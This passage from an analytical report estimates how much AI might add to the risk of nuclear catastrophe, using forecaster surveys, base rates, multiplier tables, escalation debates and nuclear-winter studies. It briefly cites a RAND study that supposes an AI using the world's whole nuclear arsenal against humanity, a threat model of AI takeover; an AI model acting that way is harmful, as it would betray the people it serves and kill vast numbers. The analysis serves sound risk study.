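| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

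Much of the difference between rows comes from the outcomes they cover. The 2005 question covered a single attack anywhere, while the 2022 question required about 800 million deaths. But the two superforecaster rows are inconsistent with each other. A war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the larger toll can't be more likely, yet the 2022 group gave it a slightly higher yearly chance than the other group gave the smaller toll. The groups were different and the gap is small, but it suggests that people who give very low probabilities don't distinguish well between sizes of disaster.

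Nobody knows whether the specialists or the superforecasters are closer to the truth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that specialists are probably too gloomy, because people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to make a career of studying them, while superforecasters have corrected their errors by seeing how their forecasts turned out. But most of those forecasts were on questions settled within months, so they are weak evidence of skill at forecasting 20 years ahead. The 2024 survey also included few people from Russia, China or Korea.

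Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), a seminar notice for a newer article, also gives the 5% and 1% figures. The notice seems to describe the same survey, so an assessor should not count it as a second one.

People's estimates still differed widely when they were asked about a specific crisis. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) asked 36 specialists and forecasters how likely each further step of escalation was in hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. In one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. If that crisis happened once a second, all-out war would be expected after 11 seconds by one participant's estimates and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

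Such gaps arise partly because small disagreements about each step multiply. If each of five steps has a 10% chance, all five happen in one crisis in 100,000, but if each has a 1% chance, they all happen in one in 10 billion. Any estimate built from a long chain of steps has this problem, which is a good reason to start from a baseline for the whole risk and adjust it.

The rest of this section uses a baseline risk of 0.3% a year for a nuclear catastrophe as Williams and colleagues defined it. That is about 6% over 21 years, which is slightly above the specialists' median and six times the superforecasters'.

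### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This rules out very high estimates, but it fits a wide range of lower ones.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% |
| 0.3% | 78% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |

If the risk of nuclear catastrophe had been 1% a year, the world would have had a little under an even chance of avoiding one until now. At a tenth of that risk, 0.1% a year, the chance would have been only about twice as high. By the usual 95% standard, the absence of a catastrophe so far excludes only risks above about 3.6% a year.

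The risk of nuclear war has also varied from year to year. Most of it probably fell in a few crises, and the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one to nine. The long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union is weak evidence about the risk of war between India and Pakistan, or about the risk from software that did not exist until recently.

Some assessors try to learn more from the record by counting close calls. Williams and colleagues compared several lists. The Future of Life Institute listed 24 incidents between 1956 and 2016, or one every two and a half years, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais found only three cases since 1945 in which a government very seriously considered nuclear use, or one every 24 years. A count is also of little use without the chance that each incident would have ended in war. If every war had to start from such an incident, a 0.3%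 yearly risk would mean a 0.75% chance of war per incident on the Institute's list and about 7% on Tertrais's.

### A worked estimate

An assessor can divide the baseline risk into false warning, inadvertent escalation and deliberate use. A war counts as false warning if the leaders who start it wrongly believe that missiles are on their way. It counts as deliberate use only if they understand the situation and still choose to fire.

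The shares used here are 20%, 50% and 30%, in that order. They are illustrative, and the forecasts give only a rough check on them. Williams and colleagues used "inadvertent" for a detonation by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack, which is called a false warning here. The median specialist thought such a detonation by 2030 slightly more likely than a deliberate one (1.3% against 1%), while the median superforecaster thought it one-fifth as likely (0.1% against 0.5%). The 20% share for false warnings is therefore close to what the superforecasters' estimates imply and lower than what the specialists' imply.

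Each share is then assigned a multiplier, which is the risk with AI divided by the risk at the same date without it. A multiplier of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The table uses three invented sets of multipliers.

| Route | Baseline | Central | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False warning | 0.06% | × 1.5 = 0.09% | × 0.5 = 0.03% | × 3 = 0.18% |
| Inadvertent escalation | 0.15% | × 1.3 = 0.195% | × 1.0 = 0.15% | × 2 = 0.30% |
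| Deliberate use | 0.09% | × 1.0 = 0.09% | × 1.0 = 0.09% | × 1.2 = 0.108% |
| Total per year | 0.3% | 0.375% | 0.27% | about 0.59% |
| Total over 20 years | 5.8% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

Under the central assumptions, shared software weakens the independent checks on a warning, and faster targeting leads to more strikes on sites with a nuclear role. The risk of deliberate use stays the same because a disarming strike on a major power remains very hard. Under the optimistic assumptions, better sensors and fault detection halve the danger from false warnings. Under the pessimistic assumptions, armed forces adopt unreliable software quickly, and better tracking could make a first strike slightly more tempting.

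A multiplier can combine good and bad effects. The central figure of 1.5 could arise if AI halves the number of false alarms but makes each one three times as likely to get past the checks, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The multiplier should also account for the chance that a state never adopts the software. If a tool would double the risk but has only a 50% chance of being adopted, the multiplier is 1.5.

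On the central figures, AI adds 0.075 percentage points to the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe, or about 1.4 points over 20 years. We give the third decimal place only so that readers can check the sums. In round terms, the three results are that AI might reduce the yearly risk by a tenth, raise it by a quarter or roughly double it, depending on assumptions that nobody can yet test. The lowest and highest totals do not form a confidence interval, because they were not derived from data.

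Williams and colleagues provide a loose comparison. They asked specialists and superforecasters how the risk would change if the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed on a way to assess AI in nuclear command and suspended its high-risk uses. The median specialist expected a 20% reduction and the median superforecaster 7%. If the whole reduction came from removing dangerous AI, that AI would make the risk 1.25 times as high by the specialists' estimate and 1.08 times as high by the superforecasters'.

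The first of these happens to match the central estimate, but that means little. The AI agreement would not cover AI in conventional targeting, and it might reduce the risk just by getting the five governments to talk. Respondents also tended to think that all the proposed policies would help. None expected the AI agreement to increase the risk, although it might delay a useful safety tool if the five states classed the tool as high-risk.

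### Which input matters most

How much risk AI adds depends most on the baseline risk. The middle half of the specialists' forecasts runs from about 0.05% to 0.97% a year. The central multipliers raise the total by a quarter, so AI would add about 0.01 percentage points a year at the bottom of that range and 0.24 at the top. Two people who agree completely about AI can therefore differ about twentyfold in their estimates of the risk it adds.

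Whether AI raises or lowers the risk depends on the multipliers. A given change in a multiplier has the most effect for inadvertent escalation, because that route accounts for the largest share of the risk. Raising its multiplier by 0.1 adds 0.015 points a year, compared with 0.006 for false warnings. But the optimist and the pessimist disagree more about false warnings, so switching from one's multiplier to the other's changes the total by the same 0.15 points for either route. For deliberate use, the switch changes the total by less than 0.02 points.

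If the optimist is right about warning systems and the pessimist is right about conventional war, the total is 0.03 + 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.42%, which is higher than the central estimate. A military could buy excellent warning software and still leave its country in more danger if the same investment speeds up its bombing of an enemy's command system.

### How double counting arises

Some wars have more than one AI-related cause. In the more plausible Chinese scenario, fear of American tracking leads China to adopt launch on warning, and a sensor error later causes a launch. An assessor who lists this war under both inadvertent escalation and false warning counts it twice. It belongs under false warning because the leaders fire when they believe missiles are coming.

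Even within one route, the reductions in risk from removing each cause alone can add up to more than the causes' combined effect. Suppose the pessimist's multiplier of 3 for false warnings is the product of 1.5 for launch on warning and 2 for bad software. Together they raise the risk from 0.06% to 0.18%, an increase of 0.12 percentage points. Fixing the software alone would cut the risk by 0.09 points, and ending launch on warning alone would cut it by 0.06, for a total of 0.15. The total is too high because some of these wars need both causes, so either remedy would prevent them and they are counted twice. Two reports that each estimate the effect of one cause may therefore both be right, even though their figures can't be added together.

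The baseline may also include AI's effect already. People who answered the 2024 survey knew about AI, and the more worried ones often mentioned new military technology. If their forecasts include the central estimate of AI's effect, a factor of 1.25, then the risk without AI is 0.3% ÷ 1.25 = 0.24% a year, and AI adds 0.06 percentage points. Multiplying 0.3% by 1.25 would then count AI twice. The survey results don't show how much risk from AI each person included, so an assessor should state whether the estimate assumes that the baseline includes it.

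### Can limited nuclear use stay limited?

First use of a nuclear weapon might kill nobody if a state fired it over an empty sea as a warning. There is a long-standing dispute over how likely first use is to lead to 10 million deaths.

Those who think a nuclear war could stay limited argue that after one or two detonations, each government would still have most of its cities and weapons, and the surviving weapons would still deter an all-out attack. A state can show restraint by choosing a remote target and then pausing. Schlesinger's small strike options of 1974 depended on this reasoning, and so does the current American interest in more short-range weapons.

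Critics reply that both governments would have to recognise the same limit while frightened and badly informed. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball argued in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) that command systems were too vulnerable for leaders to keep control of an exchange for long. A strike that the attacker considers limited may destroy a radar or command post that the other side needs to tell a small attack from a large one. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945, when only one side had them, so there is no historical evidence on whether a nuclear exchange can be kept limited.

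The two recent studies appear to disagree about whether nuclear escalation can be controlled. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, 56% of specialists chose the statement that any deliberate nuclear use was highly likely to lead to an exchange of several weapons, and only 16% chose the statement that escalation could be prevented. In the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, about two-thirds of the answers were optimistic about controlling escalation.

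Part of the explanation is that the workshops counted any detonation outside a state's own territory as nuclear use, including a remote test. Participants generally thought a test or demonstration was the most likely first step, and did not expect the United States to respond to one with a nuclear weapon. The researchers also defined optimism loosely. An answer counted as optimistic if it rated the war most likely to stop after the enemy's first use, less likely to stop after American use, and least likely to reach an American state. Chances of 40%, 35% and 25% would qualify, even though the last figure is a one in four chance of nuclear strikes on the United States.

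An exchange of several weapons can also fall well short of a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues found that a deliberate detonation by 2030 would raise the median forecast of catastrophe fourfold among specialists and nearly sevenfold among superforecasters. Multiplying the medians by those increases gives a rough estimate of the chance of 10 million deaths before 2045, about 20% for specialists and 7% for superforecasters. Neither group seems to have expected that first use would usually lead to a disaster on that scale.

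The dispute over how likely first use is to escalate affects how an assessor should think about AI. A 0.3% yearly risk of catastrophe could mean a 1.5% chance of first use with a 20% chance of escalation, or a 0.43% chance of first use with a 70% chance of escalation. If the chance of escalation is 20%, it matters a great deal whether AI helps leaders communicate and assess damage after a detonation. If it is 70%, nearly all the benefit comes from preventing the first detonation.

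The workshop figures suggested that the risk of all-out war could be reduced most at the later steps, but participants struggled to name practical ways of doing so. The researchers thought it more feasible to prevent nuclear alerts early in a crisis. The estimates implied that if an enemy alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40% to 45% chance it would do so before another 100 people had died. The chance of an alert is therefore worth estimating separately, since fear of being tracked, a false warning or a badly judged threat can each cause one.

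### Deaths from blast, fire and famine

A nuclear war's immediate toll depends mainly on how many weapons hit cities. In a 2019 Princeton simulation, a war between the United States and Russia killed about 34 million people and injured 57 million within hours. Fallout, untreated injuries and hunger would later kill more.

The largest estimates come from research on nuclear winter. Sunlight could warm the black smoke from burning cities enough to lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The smoke could then block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the war. In 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues published estimates for several hypothetical wars in *Nature Food*.

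| War | Weapons | Smoke in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, large | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

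In all three wars, famine threatens many more people than the explosions kill. These figures are based on the assumptions that international trade in food stops, that people change what they grow and eat only to a limited extent, and that the smoke rises high enough to cool the climate.

Critics dispute that last assumption most. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the smaller war between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the smoke would stay low enough for rain to remove it, with little lasting effect on the climate. Robock and others answered that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn and stopped the fire simulation too soon. A 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depended heavily on how much fuel the fires had, so either side could be right about a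 particular city.

In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by Congress, a US National Academies committee traced the effects of nuclear war from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to crops and society. The committee took the danger seriously but found large gaps in knowledge, including how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise. It called for more research and better comparison of models. An assessor should therefore neither quote 5 billion deaths as the expected result of a nuclear war nor dismiss famine as disproved.

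The choice of targets also affects how much smoke and fallout a war produces. Missile silos mostly stand in open country, where there is less to burn than in a city, so a purely counterforce war might produce less smoke. But attackers would explode many of their weapons at ground level to destroy the silos, which creates far more fallout than exploding them in the air. Counterforce strikes could also burn cities, because many command posts, ports and airfields are in or near them.

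The number of people a nuclear war would kill is more uncertain than how much AI adds to the risk of one. If AI adds 0.075 percentage points a year and each resulting war kills 10 million people, AI adds an average of 7,500 deaths a year. If each war kills 5 billion, the average is 3.75 million. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to defenders of forecasting, doubts that better probability estimates bring decision-makers real benefits, partly because most are poorly equipped to use them. That goes too far, since leaders have to weigh the risk somehow, but the probability of crossing one threshold is not enough by itself. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to judge whether a policy is worth its cost, because the rarest and largest wars may account for much of the harm.

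### Collapse and extinction

Civilisational collapse means the loss of most government, industry and trade across the world, with no guarantee of recovery. There is no agreed threshold for collapse, and no study gives a well-supported estimate of its probability. A US–Russian war that caused the worst famine in the table would very likely qualify. A war that killed 10 million people in one region would be among the worst events in history but would fall far short of collapse.

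Extinction requires that nobody survives, or too few people to sustain a population. Even in the worst case in the table, more than a billion people survive, some of them in places such as Australia and New Zealand that might still grow enough food. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated the risks of nuclear catastrophe and extinction separately. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 0.074% chance that they would cause extinction. The median specialist gave 8% and 0.55%. Both groups therefore thought that humanity would survive the great majority of wars this large.

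A team at RAND reached a similar judgement in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which looked for ways AI could kill everyone through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered nuclear war an unlikely route to extinction and pandemics a bigger threat. One of them, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that there are too many people, too widely scattered, for the world's warheads to reach them all. He adds that even burning all the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs.

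RAND's nuclear case was more extreme than any of the four scenarios because it allowed for an AI that used the whole world's arsenal against humanity. If such an attack would probably leave survivors, a war between two states that began with a mistaken warning is even less likely to cause extinction.

The conclusion is weaker if several disasters happen at once. According to The Sociable, the RAND team accepted that a capable attacker might combine methods, and treated the mass production of powerful greenhouse gases as a true extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would help cause it. A nuclear war could also leave survivors exposed to disease, further wars or a failure to rebuild. These possibilities justify assigning some probability to extinction, but evidence that AI might cause a nuclear war is not enough to show that it might end humanity.

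### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat a convincing path to catastrophe as a likely one. Suppose a crisis could set off a scenario with five steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. All five would happen in about 3% of such crises. If such a crisis occurs once every 20 years, the scenario adds about 0.16% a year to the risk, even though a reader might find every step believable. People can also underestimate the risk by calculating it for one path and leaving out the others. In the Carnegie Endowment's workshops, participants on average assigned at least 70% of the chance of all-out war to a single path, but they disagreed about which one, and for every crisis they named at least five different paths as the most likely.

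A forecast that depends on a condition should also be reported with that condition. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in late 2022 American intelligence estimated a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops at Kherson. By that estimate, the overall chance of nuclear use that autumn was 50% multiplied by the chance of an encirclement, plus the risk from other causes. Russia withdrew its troops in November, so the encirclement never happened and the estimate was not tested.

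Another error is to count all nuclear risk as AI risk once armed forces use AI widely. Using the central figures, the total risk is 0.375% a year, but 0.3 percentage points of that would exist without AI. AI adds the other 0.075 points, so calling the whole amount "the risk of AI-driven nuclear war" overstates AI's contribution by a factor of five.

An estimate that includes only harmful effects will always find that AI makes things worse. In the earlier example, leaving out the fall in false alarms raises the central multiplier from 1.5 to 3, so AI appears to add 0.165 percentage points a year instead of 0.075. An optimist who counts the better sensors but not the weaker checks gets a multiplier of 0.5 and a total of 0.315%, which makes AI look almost harmless.
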